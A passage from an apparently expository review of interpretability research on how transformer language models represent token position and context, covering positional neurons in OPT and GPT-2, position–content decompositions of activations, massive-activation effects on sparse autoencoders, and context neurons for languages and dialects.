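Each combination narrows the position to two possibilities, though each neuron alone only halves the possibilities. The sequence repeats from position 13, so a later layer would need another signal to tell the cycles apart, such as a neuron that switches on at position 13 and stays on. Voita and colleagues argue that small OPT models combine the two kinds of neuron in this way and can work out absolute position rather accurately. The ten neurons alone, used as on–off switches, could not identify every position, since they have at most 1,024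 combinations for 2,048 positions. Voita and colleagues inferred from recordings that the models combine these neurons, and did not switch neurons off to see whether later layers depend on them.

A similar division of labour exists in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much later model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how it decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. They found families of sparse features that represent the number of characters so far in the line, which they compare to place cells, brain cells that are active when an animal is at a particular location. But these are features rather than neurons. The count also restarts at every line break, so the features track a property of the text, and a survey that averages over many texts at each token position would mostly miss them.

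### Why larger models seem to have fewer positional neurons

Oscillatory neurons are the most common positional type in OPT models below 6.7 billion parameters, and the larger models have none. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, neurons that reach both extremes also disappear, and those that reach only one become more common. Voita and colleagues suggest that stronger models probably rely on something more meaningful than absolute position, even though all OPT models have position vectors.

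They also trained 125-million-parameter models for 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 batches. Only the longest run produced oscillatory neurons, although all three produced strong positional patterns of other types. If oscillatory neurons develop late in training, the larger models might simply not have reached that stage. Testing this would require recordings from large models at several stages of training.

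The threshold may also exclude more neurons in larger models. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of neurons are dead, and the live neurons in the first half of the network activate less often than those in small models. A rarely active neuron cannot get a high score. A large model could also spread its position information over many neurons, none of which reaches 0.05 alone. The survey is good evidence that sharply tuned positional neurons become rare as OPT models get larger, but much weaker evidence that large models represent position less precisely.

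The number of positional neurons also varies with depth, rising and falling once in the first third of the network and again in the rest, and the later patterns are weaker. In the first third, Voita and colleagues also found most of the neurons that detect particular words or short phrases. They hypothesise that the model first uses position locally, to recognise such phrases, and later uses it over longer stretches of text to work out meaning.

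The 350-million-parameter OPT model is an exception. It has positional neurons but no dead ones, and its neurons are not specialised for particular tokens as those of the other models are. It also normalises the residual stream after each block instead of before. A seemingly minor design choice can therefore affect what neurons do, so the OPT results may not hold for other model families.

### A challenge to the view of feed-forward layers as memories

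Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that feed-forward layers work as key-value memories. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention. In this view, a neuron's input weights are a key that matches a pattern in the text, and its output weights are a value that makes certain next tokens more likely. The neuron's activation measures how well the current text matches the key.

Many OPT neurons behave roughly like this. One in the 66-billion-parameter model activates on "weather" and its variants. Its output weights promote "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow the word, and suppress "weather" itself. Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons in this model that each detect a small group of tokens, and over 80% of these neurons have output weights that suppress the tokens they detect. This suppression adds to the memory view, which had emphasised the tokens that a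 neuron promotes.

Positional neurons are a bigger problem for the view of feed-forward layers as key-value memories. A strongly positional neuron is active at, for example, position 700 whether the text is an encyclopaedia article or a Python function, so its key does not match a textual pattern. Its output weights also do not seem to favour any meaningful set of next tokens, though Voita and colleagues offer this only as an impression. Such a neuron probably provides information for later layers to use.

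The arithmetic of the memory view still applies to positional neurons, since a key can match a position vector in the residual stream as easily as a word. But these neurons contradict the claim that all keys match text and all values are predictions. The view remains in wide use. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, introduces feed-forward layers as memories of this kind, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the same analysis to models with SwiGLU layers.

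### Positional neurons in GPT-2

Finding positional neurons in OPT did not show whether they also occur in other models, or even whether they recur across training runs. Gurnee and colleagues tested GPT-2 models that other researchers had trained from five different random starting points. They first looked for universal neurons, which have a close counterpart in the other models. For each neuron, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four models over 100 million tokens and averaged the four correlations. They then subtracted a baseline, computed the same way but with random mixtures of the other models' neurons. The difference was above 0.5 for 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium.

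Some of the universal neurons respond to absolute position, in a variety of patterns. Gurnee and colleagues identified them with Voita and colleagues' mutual information method and found them mostly in the first three layers (0 to 2). GPT-2 small has 12 layers and GPT-2 medium has 24. OPT, by contrast, has positional neurons deep into the network. Part of the difference could come from how the neurons were selected. Gurnee and colleagues concentrated on neurons with counterparts in other models, so they would have passed over a late-layer positional neuron found in only one model.

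The replication shows that the result is not an accident of one training run. But all five models had the same design and training data, so the replication cannot show whether the neurons respond to position itself or to content that tends to occur at certain positions. It also reveals little about the first position, because Gurnee and colleagues excluded BOS tokens from their correlations. They mention 105 "BOS neurons" separately, as an example of how many near-duplicates a model can contain.

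Input length also affects which neurons count as positional, so the same neuron can qualify in one study and not in another. Gurnee and colleagues computed their correlations on inputs of 512 tokens. At that length, a neuron active only at the first five positions would pass a threshold of 0.05, whereas at 2,048 tokens a neuron would have to be active at the first 18 to pass.

Gurnee and colleagues were puzzled that GPT-2 has positional neurons. A neuron that depends only on position adds the same vector at a given position in every text. Training could have put that vector in the position embedding table, which would have supplied it more consistently than a neuron does.

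They raise the same puzzle about neurons that respond to a single word, since the embedding table could hold whatever those neurons add. They suggest that these neurons extend the embedding and give it more capacity. This is plausible for words, because GPT-2 uses the same table to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens, and a single vector may not serve both purposes well. It is less convincing for position vectors, which are used only for input.

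Another possible reason is that the first layer's neurons act after the first attention block, whereas the position vector is already in the residual stream when that block runs. The neurons could therefore give later layers a position signal without disturbing the first attention block. No one seems to have tested this. Voita and colleagues also found positional neurons in a model they trained without positional encoding, so these neurons do not require a position table.

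Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, studied five GPT-2 small models in which only about 5% of neurons were universal. Setting the outputs of these neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing all the other neurons had little effect. The effect was by far the largest in the first layer. Positional neurons may be partly responsible, but the first layer also contains many universal neurons that detect single words, and Nandan and colleagues did not separate the effects of the two groups.

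### When content varies with position

A high score means that activity varies with position, but position need not be the cause. Documents often begin with titles, dates or licence notices, and programs begin by loading libraries. If researchers take their inputs from the start of documents, a neuron that responds to such content will be more active at early positions.

Suppose a neuron responds to lines of code that load libraries. In code, it is active 60% of the time in the first 100 positions and 2% of the time afterwards. Its score is 0.067, so it would count as positional if the recordings contained only code, even though it responds entirely to content.

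Using several kinds of text is a good safeguard against this. If the neuron does not activate in encyclopaedia articles or maths problems, and each source supplies a third of the inputs, its frequencies fall to 20% and 0.7% and its score to 0.02. Voita and colleagues also point out that strongly positional neurons have the same pattern in every source. Content is unlikely to make a neuron switch on and off repeatedly at the same positions in Wikipedia, maths and code, so position is by far the most plausible explanation for oscillatory neurons.

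The case is weaker for neurons that are merely more active early in the input, because almost all texts share some properties of content at the beginning. At the tenth token, for example, a model usually has little information about the topic. A neuron that responds to this lack of information would be active early in all three sources, and its activation frequency would fall smoothly as the text went on. It would belong to the third or fourth of the groups that Voita and colleagues describe, and their method could not distinguish it from a neuron that responds to position.

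The same ambiguity affects methods that label features automatically. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) classifies a sparse autoencoder feature as positional if it activates on many different tokens but at few positions. The tokens that activate one such feature are about as varied as 80 equally frequent tokens. The most frequent include "In", "#" and "package". In the printed examples, the feature activates on the first word of the text, such as "Every" in "Every industry has its". But "package" is often the first word of a Java file and "#" often begins a heading or a comment, so the feature might respond to the first position, to words that typically open a document, or to both.

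To separate these possibilities, a researcher can start inputs at random points in the middle of documents, so that typical openings no longer coincide with early positions. Another option is to use text whose content is unrelated to position. Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters in *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*. They fitted their measure of position on 60,000 random English nouns, so it could not depend on plot or typical openings. They then tested it on a parliamentary transcript and on four versions of an Agatha Christie novel in which they had shuffled blocks of four sentences.

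Pink and colleagues found that the models represent order with a one-dimensional code, which a single attention head retrieves when the model has to identify which of two passages came first. The models were about as accurate on the shuffled novel as on the original, so they did not need the plot for this task. Pink and colleagues found the code in the outputs of attention heads and did not look for neurons that respond to it.

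### Models with rotary encoding

GPT-2 (2019) and OPT (2022) use learned position vectors, while Llama 3.1 and most other open models since then use rotary encoding. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a comparable survey of positional neurons in a model with rotary encoding, so the counts and patterns from OPT and GPT-2 are best read as results about an older design.

Gurnee and colleagues included one rotary model, Pythia-160m, which rotates a quarter of each head's coordinates. About 1.3% of its neurons were universal, almost the same share as in GPT-2 medium, but the study reports no positional neurons for it. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) explains one difficulty with rotary models. Its method requires position to affect attention in a fixed pattern, but with rotary encoding, the ratio of the attention two words receive can change with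 their positions even if the query stays the same. A preliminary look at Pythia models could not rule this out.

In the broadest recent neuron survey, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) classified the neurons of 12 models, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, by their weights alone. They compared the directions a neuron responds to with the direction it adds to the residual stream. If these directions agree, the neuron strengthens something already in the stream, and if they are opposite, the neuron removes it. Neurons that strengthen are more common in the early and middle layers, while later layers tend more towards removal. Because the method involves no text, it cannot detect a response to position. In OPT, a researcher could at least compare a first-layer neuron's input weights with the stored position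 vectors, but a rotary model has no such vectors.

Whether rotary models have many positional neurons depends partly on how much information about absolute position their residual streams contain. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) compared versions of one model with different positional encodings, using probes to predict each token's position. The probes explained 99% of the variance in position at the lowest layers with an absolute encoding, but at most 32% at any layer with a rotary encoding. A decoder such as Llama could well contain more position information than these rotary encoders, because it has a causal mask that supplies some and they do not.

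*Short Data, Long Context* (2026) provides some evidence that activations in a rotary model depend on token position. In its experiment, a rotary model processed the same text 64 times in a row. The activations of matching tokens in different copies were identical at the input and grew further apart from layer to layer. The paper attributes the differences to rotary encoding, but the causal mask must also matter. If each copy could attend only to itself, all 64 would have the same activations apart from rounding, even with rotary encoding. The differences arise because later copies can also attend to earlier ones.

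If rotary decoders have positional neurons, many of them may respond to the start of the input. Ruscio and colleagues found that the influence of absolute position on attention scores falls to about a quarter after the first five positions, halves again after the twelfth and is small beyond the twenty-fifth. They measured attention rather than neurons, but neurons that depend on the same information would probably be most selective in the same range. The method of Voita and colleagues is least sensitive there, because a neuron active only at the first 12 positions of a 2,048-token input scores just 0.036. The same survey on a rotary model could therefore miss many positional neurons. Using shorter inputs, or scoring the first few dozen positions separately, would give a fairer test.

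## Separating position from content in recorded activations

The surveys of OPT and GPT-2 neurons measured whether activity varies with position. To find out how much of it position accounts for, and how much content does, researchers can split each recorded value into averages. If $h_{c,t}$ is an activation for content $c$ at position $t$, then

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + p_t + k_c + r_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all recorded values. The position part $p_t$ is the average at position $t$ minus $\mu$, and the content part $k_c$ is the average for content $c$ minus $\mu$. The remainder $r_{c,t}$ is what is left of the recorded value after subtracting the other three terms. This decomposition is a two-way analysis of variance. It works for a single neuron and for each channel of the residual stream separately.

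### A worked example

Suppose a researcher records one neuron for two tokens at three positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| river | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| the | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The overall mean is 4, the position parts are 3, −1 and −2, and the content parts are 2 for "river" and −2 for "the". For "river" at position 1, these add up to 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. The recorded value is 10, so the remainder is 1. To compare the parts, the researcher squares them and sums each kind separately over all six cells, which gives 28 for position, 24 for content and 4 for the remainder. Position accounts for 50% of the variance, content for 43% and the remainder for 7%.

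A neuron can have a large position part without responding to position alone. For example, suppose a neuron has the value 6 for "river" at position 1 and 0 in the other five cells. The same calculation attributes 40% of its variance to position, 20% to content and 40% to the remainder, even though the neuron is active only for "river" at position 1.

The shares add up exactly only if every token appears equally often at every position, which never happens in real text. Song and Zhong, who proposed this decomposition for transformers in 2023, let $c$ stand for a whole text instead of a token. Each text has exactly one token at each position, so the table is always balanced. The content part is then a text's average over all its positions, which captures lasting properties such as topic, and the effects of individual words go into the remainder. Song and Zhong found that the position parts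 lie along a smooth curve, often a spiral, and are nearly at right angles to the content parts, which cluster by topic. Typical openings still affect the position parts, so if most of the texts begin with a title, $p_1$ includes the average effect of titles.

### Averaging by position or by token

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, used a simpler, two-part version. They called the average residual stream at each position over 32,000 texts, $\mu + p_t$, the "positional vector" and everything else the "semantic vector". They studied versions of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama with different positional encodings. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had distinctive positional vectors, but by the seventh layer all positions did. In a version with a 512-token attention window and no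 positional encoding, each further layer added 512 distinctive positions. Attention in that version can carry information only that far per layer, so the later positions probably get their position information from the first few tokens.

Dong and colleagues then removed parts of the vectors of the first four tokens inside attention. In the version with rotary encoding, removing the semantic vectors raised perplexity only from 6.06 to 6.63, while removing the position parts $p_t$ raised it above 1,000. Removing the position parts of tokens 4 to 256 had almost no effect. Position therefore matters more than content at the first few tokens. Oddly, removing the whole positional vector, including $\mu$, raised perplexity only to 12.28. This may be because a first token without $p_t$ resembles an ordinary token and adds misleading information to any token that attends to it, whereas a first token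 without the whole vector adds very little.

Researchers can also average over positions while keeping tokens separate. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) computes the average behaviour of each attention head for each pair of vocabulary entries. Early in the training of three Pythia models, replacing every head with its average behaviour did not increase the loss on real text. The models later departed from these averages, at about the time they began to copy repeated sequences. The heads that departed most included some that learn from the context and some that track position. This analysis leaves the effects of position in the remainder, as Song and Zhong's does with those of the individual word. A label such as "semantic vector" or "context-specific" therefore covers everything the averages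 leave out, which can include effects of position.

### GPT-2's input, where the split is exact

The residual stream that enters GPT-2's first layer is exactly the token's vector plus the position's vector, $e(x) + p_t$. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, so there are about 6.4 million combinations of a token with one of the first 128 positions, few enough to compute them all. Chughtai and Lau did this in 2024, in a research project of a few days, for a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features whose training inputs were at most 128 tokens long. The value of a feature with input weights $w$ and bias $b$ is

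$$f(x,t) = \max\big(0,\; w \cdot e(x) + w \cdot p_t + b\big)$$

Chughtai and Lau expected each feature to respond to either the token or the position, but not both. For each feature, they averaged its value over all tokens at each position and used the highest average as a position score. Only about 50 features, or 0.2%, had a substantial score. The values of these features hardly depended on the token, and almost no feature mixed position with content.

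Before negative values are set to zero, a positional feature's activation rises and falls with position roughly like a sine wave, but it is above zero in only one stretch of the 128 tokens. Most positional features therefore cover a range of neighbouring positions. However, each of the first few positions has at least one feature of its own, and some have several. This is probably because GPT-2's vectors for neighbouring positions are further apart at the start of the input. Later neighbours have almost identical vectors, and the autoencoder's sparsity penalty discourages separate features for them.

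GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, but beyond position 128 the autoencoder's reconstructions were worse than random vectors of similar length. Positional features became active as if the token were much earlier in the text, probably in part because a sine wave that peaks once within 128 positions rises again later. Content features also activated on the wrong tokens. For example, one that normally responds to arrows such as "->" was active on the token "leep". According to the formula, this can happen because an unfamiliar position vector changes $w \cdot p_t$ for every feature and can push a content feature above zero. Anyone who used this autoencoder on longer texts could therefore mistake an effect of position for a response to meaning.

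Chughtai and Lau did not expect such a clean separation in later layers, where attention mixes position with content. They also noted that autoencoders for Pythia, which uses rotary encoding, do not seem to fail at longer lengths in the same way.

### The helix of position vectors

The sine waves come from the shape of the position vectors. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that three dimensions capture 90% of the variance among GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional position vectors, and that the vectors form a helix in those dimensions. A helix oscillates along any direction perpendicular to its axis, so a neuron or feature that responds to such a direction will oscillate with position. Yedidia excluded the first position, which is always an outlier, and found a clear helix in eight of nine GPT-2 models, all except GPT-2 XL. Token vectors lie mostly outside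 these three dimensions, which helps explain why the autoencoder could separate position from content so well.

Yedidia could not explain why training produces a helix. Normalisation may be part of the reason, because the model rescales the sum $e(x) + p_t$ before the first attention block. If the position vectors lay along a straight line and grew longer with position, rescaling would shrink the token's own vector more at later positions. On a winding curve, the vectors can differ and still have similar lengths. Gibson (2025) found that the lengths vary only moderately after the first 100 positions.

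The same oscillation appears in the average activity of autoencoder features. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025) reports that in most layers of GPT-2 small, the average over all features goes through about two cycles across the input, excluding the first token. This matches the number of turns in the helix. The oscillation disappeared when the author either set the position vectors to zero or shuffled them among the 1,024 positions.

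These tests make it very likely that the position vectors cause the oscillation, but they leave some doubt about how. Both changes worsened the model's predictions and the autoencoder's reconstructions. Shuffling would also break up a smooth curve even if every feature still responded to the same vectors. Plotting the activity against each vector's original position would show whether the features still responded to the same vectors.

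In layers 1 to 3, counting from 0, the average goes through four cycles instead of two. The author suggests that position features emerge in these layers and form a separate set in their own subspace, which doubles the frequency. The author acknowledges that this is speculative, and it rests on one small model. A simpler possibility is that some features are active on one side of the helix and others on the opposite side, so their total follows $|\cos\theta|$, where $\theta$ is the angle around the helix, which peaks twice per turn.

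### How position and content interact

Even in GPT-2's first attention block, position and content are not fully separate. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, calculated the block's attention scores from the weights, without running the model on any text. The score that the token at position $i$ gives to an earlier one at position $j$ is, apart from terms that do not affect the attention weights,

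$$s_{ij} = \frac{(e_i + p_i)\,W\,(e_j + p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\,(e_j + p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_j}$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ come from the head's query and key weights, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the numbers in $e_i + p_i$. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms. Apart from $\sigma$, three of them depend only on position or only on tokens. The two position terms together give higher scores to nearby tokens, and the term that compares two tokens gives higher scores to pairs that belong together. For example, two of the heads give "sap", the first part of "sapiens", a high score for the token "iens". But $\sigma$ appears in every term and depends on both the token and its position, so normalisation links token and position before any attention takes place. Kamoda and colleagues attribute the first token's high attention scores in this layer to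 this normalisation.

Some neurons in the same layer use position to detect a repeated word. One attention head in GPT-2 small spreads its weight about evenly over all occurrences of the current token, including the current one, so its output contains the average of their position vectors. Neuron 1168 converts this average into a number that falls by about 0.01 for each position further into the text. The rest of the layer's input to the neuron roughly cancels this slope, so position contributes a total of about −0.2 for a new word after the first 200 positions.

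If the word at position 500 also occurred at position 300, the average position of the two occurrences is 400. This is 100 lower than for a new word, so the neuron's input rises by about 1.0, to 0.8, and the neuron becomes active. If the earlier occurrence was at position 490, the average falls by only 5, the input rises by 0.05 and the neuron stays inactive. This fits the texts that activate the neuron most, in which it tends to respond to key terms that recur perhaps once a paragraph and not to very common words. The calculation treats normalisation as constant and leaves out the token's direct effect on the neuron. It also does not show whether later layers use the result.

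In the additive decomposition, much of this neuron's activity would be in the remainder, because neither the word nor its position predicts whether the word has occurred before. The neuron would also have a position part, since no word near the start of a text can repeat one from 200 tokens earlier. A survey could therefore class it as a neuron that responds to late positions, even though it detects repetition.

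### Order within a sentence

A model can also represent order in units other than tokens. To continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", it must predict the name that occurs only once. One part of the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for this task carries information about whether that name came first or second. According to *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, a short note on Neel Nanda's website, researchers can transplant this information between sentences whose names are at different token positions, with the same effect. The information therefore represents something like "second name" rather than "fourth token".

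The note also describes a test of whether GPT-2 small counts words. Each input was a fixed opening of about 19 tokens followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. A probe on the residual stream after layer 3 did much better than chance at identifying which of the seven words a token belonged to, particularly for the first few words.

Absolute position could explain much of this success. If all three word lengths are equally likely, a probe given only the token's position could identify the right word about 55% of the time, compared with 14% by guessing. But for tokens at the same position, the probe's answers were still skewed towards the correct word, so it must also have used other information. This may have been the leading space rather than a word count. The probe was applied to the last token of each word, which begins with a space only if the word is one token long. More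 words fit before a given position when they are short, so the space alone is a clue. Inputs that balance position and word length would be a fairer test.

Larger models seem to represent several kinds of position at once. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Using 5,000 inputs of 1,024 tokens, the researchers correlated each feature's direction with the distance from the start of the input, the last line break and the last full stop. Features that tracked position within the sentence or paragraph appeared mainly before layer 10, while features that tracked position within the whole input appeared throughout the network. The paragraph features did not respond to extra line breaks that the researchers added for formatting, which suggests that they track actual paragraphs.

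Gemma 2 uses rotary encoding, so these results are evidence that information about absolute position reaches the residual stream of a rotary decoder. But they do not show that Gemma 2 has positional neurons. As in the neuron surveys, some of the activity might also reflect how much information about the topic the model has processed, rather than position.

### Effects on probes, averages and feature dictionaries

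As the word-counting test shows, any probe can succeed by using position if the answer correlates with position in the training examples. Its success then reveals nothing about the property it was supposed to find.

Averaging activations can hide or exaggerate the effect of position. To test whether a component matters, researchers often replace its output with an average. An average over all positions removes the component's information about position, but an average taken separately at each position keeps it, so the component can seem unimportant even if later layers rely on it for position. Averaging over many words can exaggerate the effect of position because differences in content tend to cancel out. This may partly explain why Rahimi and colleagues found nearly identical profiles of positional importance for natural and scrambled texts. In all of these profiles, the most recent words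 matter most, increasingly so in higher layers.

The first token causes a larger problem, because a single massive activation there can dominate any measure based on variance. In an input of 1,024 tokens, LLaMA2-7B's largest value, about 2,600, adds about 6,600 to the total variance across channels. The other values have a median magnitude of 0.2. If they are roughly normally distributed, they add about 360 across all 4,096 channels, so the largest value accounts for about 95% of the total.

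Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the consequences for feature dictionaries, the sets of features that autoencoders learn. In the middle layers of ten models, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. Autoencoders reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, which makes their overall score look better than it is. If the direction's share of the variance is $w_1$, then

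$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

For GPT-2, $w_1$ is 0.97 and the ratio is about 33. An autoencoder that explains 99.6% of the total variance therefore leaves about 14% of the variance outside $w_1$ unexplained. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an autoencoder that explains 99.96% of the total variance still leaves 33% of the variance outside $w_1$ unexplained.

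The dominant direction can also distort rankings of features by importance. An autoencoder can reconstruct this direction from one feature that points along it, or from several that point partly to the side and whose sideways components cancel. Deleting one of those several features leaves the others' sideways components uncancelled and damages the model's predictions, so the deleted feature appears important. The features an autoencoder uses for this depend on its random starting point. In five models, between 43 and 48 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no counterpart in a second autoencoder with a different starting point, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A researcher who studies only the top of such a ranking may mostly be studying how the autoencoder reconstructs massive activations.

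A common precaution is to leave out the first token. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025), for example, excludes BOS, end-of-text and padding tokens when training its autoencoders. It also shuffles activations from different documents, because those from the same document are often highly correlated. Delisle and Tan found that excluding the first position reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%, which suggests that other tokens in that model also have massive activations.

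Delisle and Tan therefore removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the autoencoder's output. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the 50 most important features then had a counterpart in a second autoencoder, compared with 4% to 39.5% without this step. The method works wherever the massive activations occur and keeps data from the first token, whose activation is the clearest example of dependence on position.

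## Neurons that stay active because of what the text says

Some neurons, called context neurons, can stay active for hundreds of tokens because the tokens all belong to the same kind of text, such as French prose or a patent application. A neuron keeps no state between tokens, so the model must recompute the language or topic at every token. This computation is now fairly well understood for the first layer of GPT-2 small. It relies on attention weights that depend mostly on the distance between tokens, so position affects the neuron's activation even when the neuron responds to meaning.

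### Neurons for languages and types of document

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched for context neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They averaged each neuron's activation over a whole text and tested whether this average alone could predict the text's language, programming language or source. An average cannot distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns, so they recorded the most promising neurons at every token. One is active throughout French text and almost nowhere else. Another, in the 1-billion-parameter model, is active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages that use the same keyword. The current token therefore cannot explain its activity, and position probably doesn't either, since "return" can occur almost anywhere in a program.

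To test whether the models use these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues set them to zero at every token. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, zeroing a single French context neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. Zeroing a context neuron had almost no effect on text outside its context. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons, the loss on French text rose by only 0.2%. The larger model may well spread information about French over more neurons, so the smaller effect does not mean that it uses that information less.

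Labels such as "French neuron" are approximate. That neuron also responds to French names in text written in other languages, and many computer-code neurons are inactive inside comments. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a neuron could also respond to something so rare that no sample of text would reveal it.

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, traced the effects of a German neuron in the smallest Pythia model. Its activation distinguishes German from English with an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 means no missed cases or false alarms. When they fixed the neuron at its average value on English text, the loss on German text rose by over 10%. Using this average instead of zero removes the information about language but keeps any constant contribution that later layers rely on.

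Part of the effect is direct, because the neuron's output weights make common German tokens more likely. The rest comes through later layers, where some neurons complete common German three-token sequences only if the German neuron is active. On 189 such sequences, holding the German neuron's activation constant more than doubled the loss, though Quirke and colleagues had chosen sequences for which the neuron mattered.

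A neuron can also distinguish two languages even if the model makes little use of it, so recording its activations isn't enough to establish its effect on the loss. At some point in training, 229 neurons distinguished German from English with an F1 score above 0.85, but fixing most of them made no noticeable difference to the loss. The important German neuron was already accurate early in training, but fixing it then raised the loss by only 0.4%. The increase grew to over 10% as later layers came to depend on it.

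Context neurons also recur across training runs. In their later study of GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues labelled tokens by source and topic and measured how much the variance in a neuron's activation fell when they grouped tokens by label. Besides the medical neuron, they found neurons for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America, and many that are active on all non-English text. The same models have positional neurons, so a neuron in GPT-2 can stay active because of either the text's content or the tokens' positions.

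### How GPT-2 small summarises the preceding text

In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson worked out how first-layer neurons in GPT-2 small obtain information about context. Although normalisation mixes position with content in the attention scores, Gibson found that treating the two as separate terms typically moves only about 5% of the attention weight to different tokens. Softmax turns a sum of two terms into a product, so the weight that the token at position $n$ gives to token $x_i$ at position $i$ is approximately

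$$a_{n,i} \approx \frac{p_{n,i}\,c(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_{n,j}\,c(x_j)}$$

The weights $p_{n,i}$ are the head's positional kernel, the attention pattern it would have if every token were the same word. The factor $c(x)$ measures how strongly the head favours a particular word. Both also depend somewhat on the current token.

The kernels in this layer have three shapes. Some concentrate on the nearest few tokens, some spread their weight evenly over the whole text, and some decline slowly with distance. Gibson studied six heads with slowly declining kernels. All six have fairly weak preferences among words, so their output is roughly a weighted average of the preceding text.

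The denominator is difficult to handle because it depends on every preceding word, but it varies little for a broad head. If the words were independent draws from the same distribution, the denominator's variance would be approximately the variance of $c(x)$ times $\sum_i p_{n,i}^2$. For a head that spreads its weight evenly over 50 tokens, that sum is 1/50, so the denominator's standard deviation would be about a seventh of that of $c(x)$.

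Gibson therefore measured the six denominators once, on a calibration text with a typical share of common words such as "the" and "of", and used these values for all other texts. With the current token fixed as "the" and the position fixed at the middle of GPT-2's 1,024-token window, the six heads' combined input to neuron $j$ becomes

$$u_j \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, g_j(x_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is a single kernel that replaces the six similar ones, and $g_j(x)$ is the contribution of word $x$ to neuron $j$. After the calibration, Gibson could calculate $g_j(x)$ from the weights for every word in the vocabulary. Word order matters only through $p_i$.

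A neuron with large contributions from many words is probably sensitive to context, and Gibson found hundreds of such neurons. For neuron 704, the largest positive contributions come from words and word pieces such as "favour", "colour", "programme", "organis" and "NHS", and the largest negative ones from "color", "center", "Texas", "attorney" and "gotten". Commonwealth English therefore raises the neuron's activation and American English lowers it. The neuron was not active on the calibration text, so the method can find neurons that respond to kinds of text the researcher never ran through the model.

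Gibson checked the approximation against the six heads' real contributions on 1,000 web texts. For the typical context-sensitive neuron, the correlation was 0.95, and the approximation left 14% of the variance unexplained. It was less accurate for texts with an unusual share of common words, such as the Bible. Code also gives some heads different denominators, so researchers studying code should calibrate on it. The test covered only the input from these six heads, but the neuron's full activation also depends on the current token and the other heads. The French and German neurons are in Pythia models, which use rotary encoding, and it is not known whether they work in the same way.

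The kernel depends almost entirely on position, but it passes evidence about spelling and vocabulary to neuron 704. Finding that a head's attention follows distance therefore doesn't show that the head carries only positional information.

### How long one word can keep a neuron active

Suppose an attention head averages evenly over all tokens so far, and "colour" at position 5 is the only sign of Commonwealth English. The word makes up 1/10 of the average at position 10 but only 1/200 at position 200. If a neuron activates only when such words make up at least 3% of the average, it switches off after position 33. It stays active longer only if the text contains more signs of Commonwealth English or if another head attends selectively to "colour".

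The table compares averaging with equal weights to a kernel whose weights fall as $e^{-d/50}$, where $d$ is the distance in tokens. In the last three rows, every twentieth token is a telling word until the text changes to American English.

| | Even averaging | Declining weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of a word at position 5, seen from position 10 | 10% | 9.9% |
| Share of the same word, seen from position 200 | 0.5% | 0.04% |
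| Combined share of telling words that keep recurring | About 5% | 4.1% to 6.0% |
| Tokens until the neuron switches off, if the change comes after 200 tokens | 133 | 34 |
| Tokens until the neuron switches off, if the change comes after 600 tokens | 400 | 34 |

With either kernel, the neuron stays active as long as the evidence keeps recurring. After the evidence stops, a neuron that receives an even average of earlier tokens stays active longer if more text came before, even though it responds only to vocabulary. If the weights decline with distance, the neuron takes the same time to turn off wherever the evidence stops.

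Selective attention slows the dilution but does not prevent it. If a head gives "colour" 20 times the weight of each other word, its share at position 200 is 20/219, or about 9%. To keep half the weight at that position, "colour" would need 199 times the weight of each other word, which requires an attention score 5.3 higher than theirs. In later layers, a nearby token may already contain a summary of earlier text, so a head can pick up the topic from that token even if the original evidence is far away.

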